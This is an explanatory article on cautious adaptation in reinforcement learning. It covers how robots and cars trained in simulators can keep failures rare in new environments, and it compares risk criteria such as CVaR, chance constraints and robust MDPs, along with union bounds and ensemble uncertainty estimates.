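# Cautious adaptation in reinforcement learning: keeping failures rare when a policy meets a new environment

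## What is cautious adaptation, and how does it differ from ordinary transfer learning?

Cautious adaptation is the problem of adjusting to an unfamiliar environment while keeping serious failures rare during the adjustment. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error, and it matters most for machines such as cars and robots, whose errors can break something or hurt someone. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, explain the idea through an experienced driver who picks up a rental car. She does not know how hard it brakes, how it steers or how wide it is, so she drives slowly, takes wide turns and watches what the car does. Within minutes she drives normally. She knows from years in other cars what can go wrong and roughly how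 cars differ, so she can tell where to be careful.

A planetary rover that has only driven on Earth is in a similar position. So is a robot trained in a simulator, which is the usual case in this literature. Trial and error in a simulator can't damage the robot, but the simulated physics never quite matches the real machine's. Roboticists call this mismatch the sim-to-real gap, and the robot has to adapt to it in the real world, where a fall costs money.

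Engineers worked on part of this problem long before reinforcement learning existed. Adaptive control aims to keep a system stable when its behaviour is uncertain or changes over time. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to the 1960s, with early uses in high-performance aircraft and industrial plants. Much of its literature is about constructing mathematical functions that certify stability, which is hard to do for each new system. Reinforcement learning usually does without such a certificate, so safety during learning has to be addressed in another way.

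### The vocabulary

A standard test problem, the half-cheetah, is enough to introduce the terms. It is a simulated two-legged runner whose job is to run as fast as possible. The *state* is the set of variables that describe the situation at one moment, here the position of the body, the angles of its joints and their speeds. An *action* is what the learning system, or *agent*, can do at that moment: apply a certain torque at each joint. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes in response to an action. In the usual notation,

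$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t),$$

which means that the next state is a random draw from a distribution that depends on the current state and action. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number such as the distance it has just moved forward. An *episode* is one run from a starting position to an end, and a *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes.

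Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right].$$

The factor $\gamma$, at most 1, gives later rewards less weight. The formula has no separate term for failures, so a fall affects $J$ only through the reward. The fall may cut the run short or incur a penalty that the designer wrote in.

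Methods also differ in whether the agent learns the dynamics. A *model-free* method improves the policy directly from experience, without learning $p$. A *model-based* method first learns an approximation of $p$, then uses it to choose actions or train a policy. Model-based methods tend to need less data. In *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018) trained model-based agents on the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours of real-world experience, while the model-free agents they compared took the equivalent of about two days. A model also helps an agent act cautiously, because the agent can estimate where an action leads before taking it, and a simulated collision does no damage. CARL, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues propose, relies on this.

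### Two phases

Zhang and colleagues give the problem a definite form, which they call safety-critical adaptation. It has a pretraining phase and an adaptation phase.

During pretraining, the agent practises in a range of *source environments*, usually simulations, where failures do no real harm. These environments differ in a variable $z$ that the agent never observes. In one driving task, $z$ is the width of the car, which is chosen at random before each episode. The episode usually continues even if the agent reaches a *catastrophic state*, one that the designers have declared unacceptable, such as a collision.

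The agent then moves to the *target environment*, where the value of $z$ is generally one that did not occur in training and often lies outside the training range. For example, the simulated cars in pretraining were between 0.05 and 0.1 wide in the simulator's units, and the widest test car was 0.20. In the target environment, a catastrophic state ends the episode at once. The agent keeps learning there, so its behaviour can change a good deal between the first episode and the tenth.

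Zhang and colleagues judge a method by how much reward it reaches in the target environment, how quickly it gets there, and how few catastrophes occur along the way. They measure reward by the best episode so far within a short adaptation period (ten episodes in most of their tasks), averaged over ten independent runs. They measure safety by the cumulative number of catastrophes since adaptation began. This count is essential because the reward score reflects only the best episode, so an agent could crash in nine episodes and still score well by driving well in one.

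The target environments were also simulated, so the severity of failure there is assumed. Ending the episode represents wrecking a car, but it is less severe than a real wreck because the next episode begins with an intact car.

### Two robots with the same learning curve

Cautious adaptation resembles *transfer learning*, the much larger field that studies how experience in one task can help with another, but the two define success differently. A common form of transfer learning in robotics is fine-tuning, in which a policy trained in one environment continues its training in the next.

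In *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) define the goal of transfer as learning an optimal policy for the target environment, meaning the one with the highest expected return. The usual measures follow from this goal. In *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, Taylor and Stone (2009) list five: initial performance, final performance, total reward over the learning period, the ratio of total reward with transfer to total reward without it, and the time needed to reach a set level of performance. Zhu and colleagues add several more, such as sensitivity to settings and the amount of prior knowledge a method needs. Their introduction mentions that exploration can be unsafe in driving and health care, but none of their measures counts failures. A 2025 thesis, *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*,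 still describes the field's common metrics as generally defined on the reward.

Suppose two robots enter a new building with policies trained in the same simulator, and each gets ten episodes to adapt. Both earn 40 points in the first episode and 5 more in each one after that, so both finish on 85 with a total of 625. Robot A runs fast and falls near the end of each of its first eight episodes, but its speed makes up for the time it loses on the floor. Robot B starts at a careful walk, speeds up gradually and never falls. All five of Taylor and Stone's measures depend only on the learning curve, which is identical for both robots, so A and B tie on every measure. Under cautious adaptation, B is clearly better because it avoids A's eight falls.

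Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each fall may not be enough, because a robot that runs fast enough can outweigh the penalty. At 5 points a fall, A's total drops to 585 and B wins. But a robot C that also falls eight times, and runs fast enough to earn 10 points more than A in every episode before the penalty, totals 685 and beats B. A larger penalty would reverse the result, but somebody has to choose it, and it is not obvious how to do so for a fall that might destroy the robot. Counting failures separately at least keeps the trade-off visible. Turning that count into a bound is a difficult problem that involves measures of risk.

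Something close to this artificial example has happened in practice. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, fine-tuned a trotting policy for a four-legged robot with and without a *safety filter*, a component that switches control to a recovery policy when the robot is about to leave safe limits. The policy learned at almost exactly the same pace in both cases, but failures (falls, collisions and the like) averaged 14.25 per run without the filter and 7.5 with it, a difference that the learning curves don't show. These are averages over only four runs, from a starting policy that the researchers had deliberately made fragile. The learning curves come from a move between two physics simulators, and the failure counts seem to as well, so the absolute numbers are weak evidence of how often real robots would fail.

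Taylor and Stone point out that transfer learning researchers can either count the time spent on source tasks against an agent or leave it out, and that most leave it out. Cautious adaptation makes the same assumption and extends it to failures on source tasks. This is reasonable when the source is a simulator, but less so when it is a fleet of real vehicles.

### Three close relatives

*Domain randomization* trains a policy in many simulated environments with randomly drawn physical parameters, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, varied 95 parameters, including the masses of a robot arm's links, the damping of its joints and the friction of a puck, and trained the arm to push the puck to a target. They then used the policy on a real arm with no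 further training. What they maximised was

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\left[J(\pi, \mu)\right],$$

the return averaged over simulators $\mu$ drawn from a distribution $\rho$. An average of this kind can hide a few environments in which the policy does very badly.

Such a policy does adapt to some extent. The weights of Peng and colleagues' network were fixed, but its memory let it infer something about the arm it was controlling from the recent history of states and actions. They report that it coped with dynamics quite different from those in training. But the method gives the policy no reason to act more carefully when the environment is strange and less carefully once it is familiar. Daneshmand and colleagues complain that randomization tends to produce over-conservative policies, which never use the robot's full capabilities. They add that the alternatives that infer the dynamics on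 the fly generally assume the real world falls within the range of the simulations, which they consider often unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues say their own setting closely follows domain randomization. The main difference is that their agent switches to an explicitly cautious way of choosing actions when it enters the target environment.

*Meta-learning*, or learning to learn, aims to make adaptation fast. Nagabandi and colleagues trained a model of the dynamics so that a small amount of recent data would be enough to correct it. Their training procedure updates the model on the last $M$ time steps, tests the updated model on the next $K$ steps, and then adjusts the original model so that the *updated* one predicts better. They tested this on a small six-legged robot, with about 30 minutes of data each from carpet, styrofoam and turf. The robot could then compensate within moments for a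 missing leg, a slope or a load it had to pull, none of which had occurred in training.

Quick adaptation should often mean fewer accidents, since the agent spends less time using a wrong model. But the objective is prediction accuracy, and the tests measured return and how closely the robot followed a given path. A prediction error that sends the robot off a ledge counts no more than an equally large error on open floor. The agent also needs those $M$ steps of experience before it can correct anything, and a single step may be enough for an accident. Zhang and colleagues regard the approach as complementary to theirs but note that it includes no notion of safety. The only safety measure Nagabandi and colleagues mention is a separate policy that kept the robot inside the test area while they gathered data.

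*Safe exploration* is also concerned with failures. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández ask how an agent can avoid, or at least minimise, the damage that its own exploration causes. In the pure case, the agent starts with no knowledge and must learn which actions are dangerous while it learns the task, in the same environment. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is difficult and hazardous. Such an agent has no reason to avoid a wall until it has hit one, whereas the rental-car driver already knows to avoid walls even though she has never driven *this* car.

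Cautious adaptation seems best regarded as a part of safe reinforcement learning, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines broadly enough to cover safety during learning, during deployment, or both. It is distinguished by the source of the agent's initial knowledge, which is experience in related environments where failure did little harm. Few researchers now insist that a safe learner start with no prior knowledge. García and Fernández's own algorithm starts with a behaviour that is known to be robust, if not very good, and improves on it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents an algorithm whose starting policy can come from a simulator or a small set of earlier data, which is very nearly the two-phase setting of cautious adaptation.

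### What is new in a new environment

Almost anything could change between source and target. For the half-cheetah, Zhu and colleagues list the space in which it can move, the torques available to it, the reward, the dynamics, the starting posture and the length of an episode. Studies of cautious adaptation mostly change only the dynamics. The floor may be more slippery, the load heavier, the car wider or the pole to balance longer, or a joint may stop working. Zhang and colleagues tested the half-cheetah with a disabled joint, and in another task they gave a robotic hand larger balls to rotate in its palm.

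The task normally stays the same, so the agent has to learn new physics but not a new goal, like a driver getting used to a rental car. The target environment also usually stays fixed once the agent arrives. Environments that keep changing are a harder problem, and *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) finds little work on safety in them, though there is some in transfer learning and meta-learning.

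The definition of a catastrophe is also fixed, but the set of dangerous positions can still change between environments. In Zhang and colleagues' driving task, a catastrophe is always contact with the edge of the road. The agent observes its coordinates, speed and steering angle, but not its width. A position that is safe for a narrow car may put a wide one in contact with the edge, so the agent has to discover which positions are dangerous without touching the edge too often.

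## What can it mean to bound the risk?

Zhang and colleagues count catastrophes after they happen, but anyone who sends a robot into a new building would rather have a limit on the risk in advance. "Keep the risk below 1%" is too vague a limit, since the 1% could refer to a single step, an episode or the whole adaptation period, and to that building or an average over many. Researchers mainly use four criteria, and a policy can do well on one and badly on another.

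### Four criteria

Let $c_t$ be the cost at step $t$, for example 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and let $C = \sum_t c_t$ be the total cost of an episode.

The most common approach puts a budget $d$ on the *expected cost*. This gives a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d.$$

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this formulation's popularity to convenience. The cost has the same form as the return, so an algorithm can combine both in one weighted sum. Most versions also discount later costs, which is odd for safety. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a crash at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start.

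A *chance constraint* limits the probability that an episode ever reaches the set $S_{\text{cat}}$ of catastrophic states:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left(s_t \in S_{\text{cat}} \text{ for some } t \le T\right) \le \delta.$$

This is probably what most people mean by a 1% risk of a crash. It is hard to optimise directly, and Wachi and colleagues find that most work uses an approximation or makes extra assumptions. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, leave out discounting when they use a chance constraint, because a future threat often matters as much as a present one.

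*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u(C)\,du, \qquad \text{VaR}_u(C) = \min\{z : \mathbb{P}(C > z) \le u\}.$$

Here $\text{VaR}_u$, the value at risk, is the smallest cost that no more than a fraction $u$ of episodes exceed. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR equals the expected cost, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst possible outcome. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) also uses $\alpha$ for the tail fraction, but Chow and colleagues use it for the confidence level, so their 0.9 corresponds to 0.1 in this formula.

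The remaining criterion is the *worst case over a set of possible dynamics* $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}[C] \le d.$$

A decision problem with such a set is called a robust Markov decision process. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the idea to 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The set is supposed to contain every version of the dynamics that is plausible given the data. One way to build it, used in *Fuz-RL* (2026), is to include all dynamics within a fixed distance of a nominal model. The formula still averages over chance outcomes within each environment. A limit on the worst possible *outcome* would be far stricter, and Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage.

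### Two policies on two floors

Suppose a robot will work in a building whose floor is either dry or wet, and its operators consider the two equally likely. Under policy A, the robot falls rarely but hard, and only on the wet floor. Under policy B, it falls more often but lightly, and equally often on both floors. Under either policy, it falls at most once per episode.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
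| Falls on the dry floor | none | 6% of episodes, cost 2 each |
| Falls on the wet floor | 2% of episodes, cost 10 each | 6% of episodes, cost 2 each |
| Expected cost | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Chance of a fall | 1% | 6% |
| CVaR, worst 1% of episodes | 10 | 2 |
| Expected cost on the worse floor | 0.20 | 0.12 |

A is better on expected cost and on the chance of a fall. B is better on CVaR because its falls are light, and better in the worst case because its performance doesn't depend on the floor. If A fell in 1% of episodes on each floor, its expected cost, chance of a fall and CVaR would stay the same, but its worst-case figure would drop to 0.10, below B's.

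The result for CVaR also depends on the tail fraction. Over the worst 10% of episodes, A scores 1.0 and B scores 1.2, so A is now better. Under either policy, fewer than 10% of episodes contain a fall, so the worst 10% include all the falls and CVaR is ten times the expected cost. When failures are rare, CVaR adds no information beyond the expected cost unless the tail fraction is smaller than the failure rate. For example, if a robot crashes in 1% of episodes, a CVaR constraint with $\alpha$ set to 10% is equivalent to an expected-cost constraint.

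### What each bound leaves open

If the cost is the number of failures, an expected cost of 0.1 per episode could mean one failure in 10% of episodes or ten failures in 1% of episodes, with none in the rest. The ambiguity disappears if a catastrophe ends the episode, as it does in Zhang and colleagues' target environments. Each episode then has at most one failure, so the expected cost without discounting equals the chance of a failure.

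A chance constraint does not account for how bad a failure is. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one option costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the other costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. With a 30% tail, value at risk, the quantity behind a chance constraint, is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimised it would choose the second. CVaR gives the opposite ranking. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as a collision, but not when the size of the cost matters. Even "collision" can be too broad a category if it covers both a scraped kerb and an injured pedestrian.

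CVaR does take severity into account, but it depends on the probabilities it is given. Majumdar and Pavone describe a theorem that each of a wide class of risk measures, including CVaR, equals the worst-case expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as in the original. This helps if the model underestimates the probability of a danger by a factor of five, but not if it gives the danger a probability of zero, since ten times zero is still zero. For example, a robot whose simulators never included ice can fail to take precautions against it, however risk-averse its designers make it.

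The worst-case criterion has the same weakness at the edge of its set, and widening the set makes the policy more cautious. A common assumption used to make the computation manageable, that the set is *rectangular*, also causes excess caution. In a rectangular set, the worst dynamics can differ freely from one state, or one state and action, to the next. But in a typical adaptation problem, one hidden fact, such as the width of the car, applies everywhere. A rectangular set lets the car be wide at one corner and narrow at the next, so the policy has to guard against situations that cannot occur.

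Averaging over environments raises a similar problem, because an average failure rate of 1% can mean a rate of 10% in a tenth of the environments and zero in the rest. The manufacturer of a thousand robots may be content with the average, but an owner whose robot works in one of the bad environments faces a 10% failure rate. Training on randomised simulators with an expected-cost budget has this weakness if the budget applies only to the average over simulators.

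*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of training can fail even when every simulator is close to reality. In its example, a riskier action and a safer one can both lead to a state that earns reward but also incurs a cost at every later step. With a mismatch of five percentage points, the chance of reaching that state in simulation is 55% for the riskier action and 50% for the safer one. In the real environment, the chances are 60% and 55%. The budget allows exactly 55%. The best policy in simulation therefore takes the riskier action, which just meets the budget there but exceeds it in reality, where only the safer action would meet it. A smaller mismatch makes the violation smaller but never removes it, because the optimal policy uses the whole budget. All the simulators in the example are identical, so averaging over them does not cause the failure.

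### Risk over the whole adaptation period

A 1% risk per episode sounds small. Over 100 independent episodes, however, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

A single failure may destroy the robot, so a useful bound on risk has to cover the whole adaptation period, starting with the first step in the target environment.

Wachi and colleagues divide safe reinforcement learning algorithms into those that aim to guarantee safety during training and those that aim to guarantee it only once learning has converged, and merely encourage it before then. Methods with a budget on cumulative cost usually belong to the second group, whose guarantee comes too late for cautious adaptation. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* requires every policy the agent uses during learning to meet the budget. But the budget still limits only the expected cost per episode, so a budget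 of 0.1 allows an expected total cost of 10 over 100 episodes.

The standard tool for combining risks is the *union bound*, also known as Boole's inequality. If $F_i$ is the event of a failure in episode $i$, then

$$\mathbb{P}(F_1 \text{ or } F_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } F_n) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{P}(F_i).$$

The probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the failure probabilities for each episode, because the sum counts every run with a failure at least once and counts it again for each further failure. This holds whether or not the failures are independent. An operator who will accept a 1% risk over 100 episodes can therefore allow 0.01% in each. The operator can also allow 0.5% in the first episode and halve the allowance in each later one, which keeps the total below 1% however many episodes the robot runs.

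The same inequality applies to the steps within an episode, where the sum is the expected number of steps that the agent spends in catastrophic states. Wachi and colleagues use this to show that a policy which keeps that number below $\delta$ also satisfies a chance constraint at $\delta$, which is useful because expected costs are much easier to optimise. One version of Zhang and colleagues' CARL penalises the sum of predicted catastrophe probabilities, which bounds the true risk only if those predictions are not too low. The other version averages the worst predicted returns, much like CVaR.

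The union bound is looser when failures coincide more often. For 100 independent risks of 0.01%, the sum is 1% and the true probability of at least one failure is 0.995%. At 1% each, the sum is 100% and the true probability is 63%. The bound can be much looser within an episode if the sum counts one accident many times. If a robot falls in 1% of episodes and then lies on the floor for 50 steps, the sum counts that 1% risk 50 times and reaches 50%. Counting only the first step of each fall corrects this.

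Failures with a common cause are harder to bound tightly. Suppose that 1% of buildings have a slippery floor, and that the robot falls in every episode in those buildings and in no others. Before anyone knows which building it will enter, its risk in each episode is 1%, so the union bound over 100 episodes is 100%. Yet the chance of any fall at all is only 1%. Adaptation is prone to this pattern because the unknown fact about the environment stays the same from one episode to the next. A risk of 1% per episode can mean a risk of anywhere from 1% to 100% of at least one failure over 100 episodes, and the 63% holds only if episodes are independent. The union bound is still valid, but it may lead an operator to demand far more caution than the risk justifies.

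### Why no bound can hold in every environment

All these criteria need either probabilities or a set of possible dynamics. A simple argument shows that a method can't be of much use if it keeps failures rare in *any* new environment, with no assumptions about the environment.

Imagine a rover that has to collect samples on the far side of a strip of dark sand. On planet Firm, the sand bears its weight. On planet Soft, the rover sinks and is lost. The planets are otherwise identical, and nothing the rover can observe before it drives onto the sand differs between them. Let $q$ be the probability that it ever does so. Since its observations up to that point are the same on both planets, $q$ must be the same too. Therefore

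$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{Firm}}(\text{success}) \le q = \mathbb{P}_{\text{Soft}}(\text{loss}).$$

If the rover keeps its risk of loss below 1% on every planet, it collects the samples less than 1% of the time on the planet where crossing is perfectly safe. If it always crosses, it is certain to be lost on Soft. Neither a better learning algorithm nor a longer wait can improve on this, because no observation before the crossing carries information about the sand.

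Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call a close variant the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. They group the ways around it into three kinds, by what each assumes. Most theoretical work assumes the agent can recover from any error, for instance because something resets it periodically. Some of this work compares the agent only with what it could still achieve from its present position, so an agent already in Hell counts as a success. Other work gives the agent prior knowledge, such as the exact safety constraint or a policy known to be safe. The third kind gives the agent outside help. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with a mentor can come close to the mentor's performance while asking less and less often, provided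 that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones.

These assumptions often occur together. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) discusses two earlier results that guarantee safety under constraints the agent does not know at first. Both work without a mentor but require a policy known to be safe with some margin, periodic resets, and costs that the agent can observe.

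The rover's problem is arguably contrived, because real sand usually gives some warning. A sensible driver would put one wheel on it to see whether it slipped, much as the rental-car driver tries the brakes gently before she needs them. This kind of caution can be very effective if danger builds up gradually and a small test is survivable. The argument rules out a guarantee only for environments where those conditions may not hold.

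In cautious adaptation, the prior knowledge comes mostly from the source environments. If the sand is soft in one of a hundred simulated worlds, and the real planet is like a random draw from those worlds, crossing it carries a 1% risk. If the real planet comes from somewhere else, we can't calculate the risk from the simulations. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* assumes instead that a set of plausible models contains the true dynamics with high probability, and that the agent starts with a policy that is safe for every model in the initial set. As and colleagues assume that the expected future cost varies smoothly from state to state, and they add a penalty for the mismatch between simulator and reality. Their guarantee holds if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the real mismatch, which they acknowledge nobody can measure without data from the real system. Zhang and colleagues,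 whose target environments often lie outside the training range, claim no bound.

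## How can an agent tell that it does not know the new environment?

Every bound in the previous section requires either probabilities or a set of plausible dynamics. To supply either, the agent needs an estimate of how much it does not know about the environment.

### Chance and ignorance

Suppose a car brakes from 36 km/h twice on the same road, and wind and small bumps make it stop after 9.8 metres the first time and 10.3 the second. This kind of variation, usually called *aleatoric uncertainty*, remains however much data the agent collects. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of knowledge. The driver of a rental car may not know whether it stops in 8 metres or 12, but one firm press on the brake would remove most of that uncertainty.

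The standard way to represent both with neural networks is a *probabilistic ensemble*, a group of networks that all predict the next state. Each network $e$ outputs a mean $\mu_e$ and a variance $\sigma_e^2$. The networks start from different random weights and often train on different resamples of the data, so they tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are sparse. For a single quantity, the variance of the combined prediction has two parts:

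$$\text{Var} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sigma_e^2}_{\text{predicted noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) treat the predicted noise as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic. They use the model only where disagreement is low, and end a simulated run once too much uncertainty has built up. A small one-wheeled robot trained this way beat a conventional controller at racing after 11 minutes of real driving. But its model learned from the same robot that it controlled, whereas in cautious adaptation most of the data come from other environments.

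The formula also does not fully separate epistemic uncertainty from noise. If the networks are too simple for the problem, they all make the same error, which typical ensembles count as noise, according to *JUCAL* (2026). In an example in *Position* (2025), a biased ensemble overestimates the noise and underestimates epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that disagreement between the networks mainly reflects randomness in training, which is only one source of epistemic uncertainty. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), the same disagreement counts as epistemic if one will eventually pick a single network, but as part of the aleatoric term if one always uses the networks' average.

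### A hidden variable can look like noise

In Zhang and colleagues' setting, a model trains across many environments without seeing the variable $z$ that distinguishes them, so it can at best learn their average:

$$p(s' \mid s,a) = \int p(s' \mid s,a,z)\,p(z \mid s,a)\,dz.$$

A simulator might include cars that stop from 36 km/h in anything between 8 and 12 metres, with every distance equally likely, though any one car always stops in the same distance. The model's only inputs are the speed and the brake pedal, so its best prediction is 10 metres with a standard deviation of 1.15 metres. Given enough data, every network in the ensemble learns this prediction. Their disagreement is then close to zero, and the formula counts almost all the uncertainty as chance, even though no particular car's stopping distance is random.

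Zhang and colleagues intend their ensemble to capture epistemic uncertainty about $z$. Some of this uncertainty may appear as disagreement among the ensemble's members when data are limited, but ordinary training does not guarantee this.

A planner is the part of the agent that compares possible action sequences. One that penalises only disagreement would treat an unfamiliar car as if the car's behaviour were fully known. The planner in CARL, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, avoids this mistake because its simulated outcomes include the predicted noise as well as the disagreement.

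Even a planner that includes the noise can misjudge the risk if it draws the noise afresh at every step. Over ten stops, independent draws give the total distance a standard deviation of 3.7 metres, because long and short stops partly cancel. If the car has a fixed but unknown stopping distance, the correct figure is 11.5 metres. The planner therefore underestimates the chance that a car's brakes are consistently poor and overestimates how much one car varies from stop to stop. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a related error in ordinary ensemble simulations that choose a network at random for each step. In their example, a simple random walk looks considerably more random than it is.

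The planner also has no reason to gather information about noise. Testing the brakes early is very useful if the stopping distance is a fixed property of the car, but would be pointless if it were random.

### Inferring the environment from recent experience

An agent can estimate $z$ from the last few states and actions instead of averaging over it. If the car just slowed less than usual when braking, its brakes are probably weak.

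*GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) trains such an estimator in a common way. In simulation, one network compresses the true physical parameters into a vector $z$, which the policy uses as an extra input. Another network then learns to reproduce $z$ from the recent history alone, since the true parameters are not available on a real robot.

Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, also estimate how precise the result is. Each observed transition contributes its own bell-shaped estimate of $z$, and the agent multiplies them together. For a one-dimensional $z$, the variance after $N$ transitions satisfies

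$$\frac{1}{\sigma_N^2} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

If a single transition determines the stopping distance to within 1 metre, four determine it to within 50 centimetres and a hundred to within 10. Han and Feng prove that the expected cost of a policy that uses the estimate is at most

$$d + L_c\,\epsilon(N),$$

where $d$ is the cost budget, $\epsilon(N)$ is the expected error in $z$ and $L_c$ measures how strongly that error affects the cost. The proof assumes that the real environment falls within the range of the simulated ones.

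The method was tested in simulation, on a navigation task with a cost limit of 10. When the agent relied on its estimate without extra caution, the cost began above the limit and fell as the estimate improved. When it also started cautiously and relaxed later, the average cost was 8.9, compared with 35.9 for domain randomization. The added caution also lowered the average reward to about 50, compared with 83 for domain randomization. The cost stayed below the limit even in test environments outside the training range, which the proof does not cover.

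An agent could also plan with its whole belief about the environment instead of a single estimate. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows how to update a belief about the current state and the type of environment while planning. With this approach, testing the brakes is useful because the result can change later decisions. But the belief can only include changes that the model represents.

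### Five models on ice

Suppose five models have trained on the cars that stop in 8 to 12 metres, and the target environment is an icy road where the car needs 30. The models predict 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 metres, each with a standard deviation of 1.15. Their disagreement is only 0.14 metres, even though the true distance is 17 standard deviations from the combined prediction.

The networks in the ensemble agree on ice because their inputs, the speed and the brake pedal, are the same as on a dry road. An ensemble's disagreement depends only on its inputs, so it can reveal an unfamiliar state or action, but not changed physics in a familiar one. Adding more networks would not help. A camera that showed the ice might help, if the networks disagreed about the unfamiliar image.

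A fraction of a second of braking is far more informative. At 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, stopping in 10 metres requires a deceleration of 5 m/s², while stopping in 30 metres requires only 1.7 m/s². After 0.2 seconds the car should have slowed by 1 metre per second but has slowed by only a third of that. A speed sensor accurate to 0.1 metres per second would easily detect the difference, and the car would have travelled only about 2 metres. But the car has to brake early to benefit, because with the weaker braking it would hit a wall at 29 km/h if it first braked 10 metres away.

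Detecting that a model is wrong is easier than correcting it. Suppose the agent adds one icy stop to 999 old ones at the same speed and retrains its model with equal weight on each. The predicted mean stopping distance rises from 10 metres to 10.02. Even 20 icy stops added to 1,000 old ones raise it only to 10.4. Zhang and colleagues keep their pretraining data in the training set during adaptation because they find it makes learning more stable. Here, keeping the old data would slow the correction unless recent data had extra weight.

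Estimating $z$ can also make an agent more certain of a wrong answer when the true value lies outside the range it assumes. For example, an agent might assume that every car stops in 8 to 12 metres and that its measurements have a standard error of half a metre. If it then observes a stop of 30 metres, Bayes' rule moves almost all the probability to the upper end of the range, and the agent concludes that the car stops within a couple of centimetres of 12 metres. Han and Feng's formula has a similar weakness outside the training range, because every transition adds precision whether or not it resembles anything from the simulator.

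Queeney and colleagues try to detect this situation with an estimator that takes an additional random input, so it can produce many estimates of $z$ from the same history. Training makes these estimates agree on histories from the simulator. If they differ widely on the real robot, the system moves $z$ towards a special value for which the policy has learned to withstand external pushes. Since the check uses the recent history, it can respond to ice after a few moments of braking. However, training does not force the estimates to differ on unfamiliar histories, so they can still agree on a wrong value.

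A few transitions also give the agent little information about anything it hasn't tried. Braking on ice doesn't show how the car steers on ice, or whether the next street is icy too. With so little data, the agent may not be able to tell whether to correct the simulator's model or replace it. *Calibration-risk routing for controlled world-model adaptation* (2026) tries both and uses held-out target data to decide which model predicts better. This only helps once the agent has enough data to split, and collecting that data is dangerous.

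### How accurate are the estimates of uncertainty?

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, its 90% intervals should contain the outcome 90% of the time. Safety proofs often make a similar assumption. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) counts a model as plausible if it lies within $\beta$ standard deviations of the prediction, and its proof requires the true dynamics to be among the plausible models with high probability. In the icy road example, $\beta$ would have to be more than 17 to include the true dynamics.

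Ensembles are not always well calibrated, even when the dynamics stay the same. Shahid and Fleming (2025), in *HopCast*, tested them on five systems of differential equations, including models of predator and prey populations and of chaotic flow. The networks predicted many steps ahead by feeding their own predictions back in. The error measure was the sum of squared differences between stated and actual coverage for nine intervals, from 10% to 90%. The best way of carrying uncertainty from step to step had an average error of 0.075, or a gap of about 9 percentage points at every level. The worst had an error of 0.68, or about 27 points. Adding networks widened the intervals only up to a point, so an overconfident ensemble could stay overconfident. Shahid and Fleming's own method, which estimates errors from those in similar past situations, scored 0.046.

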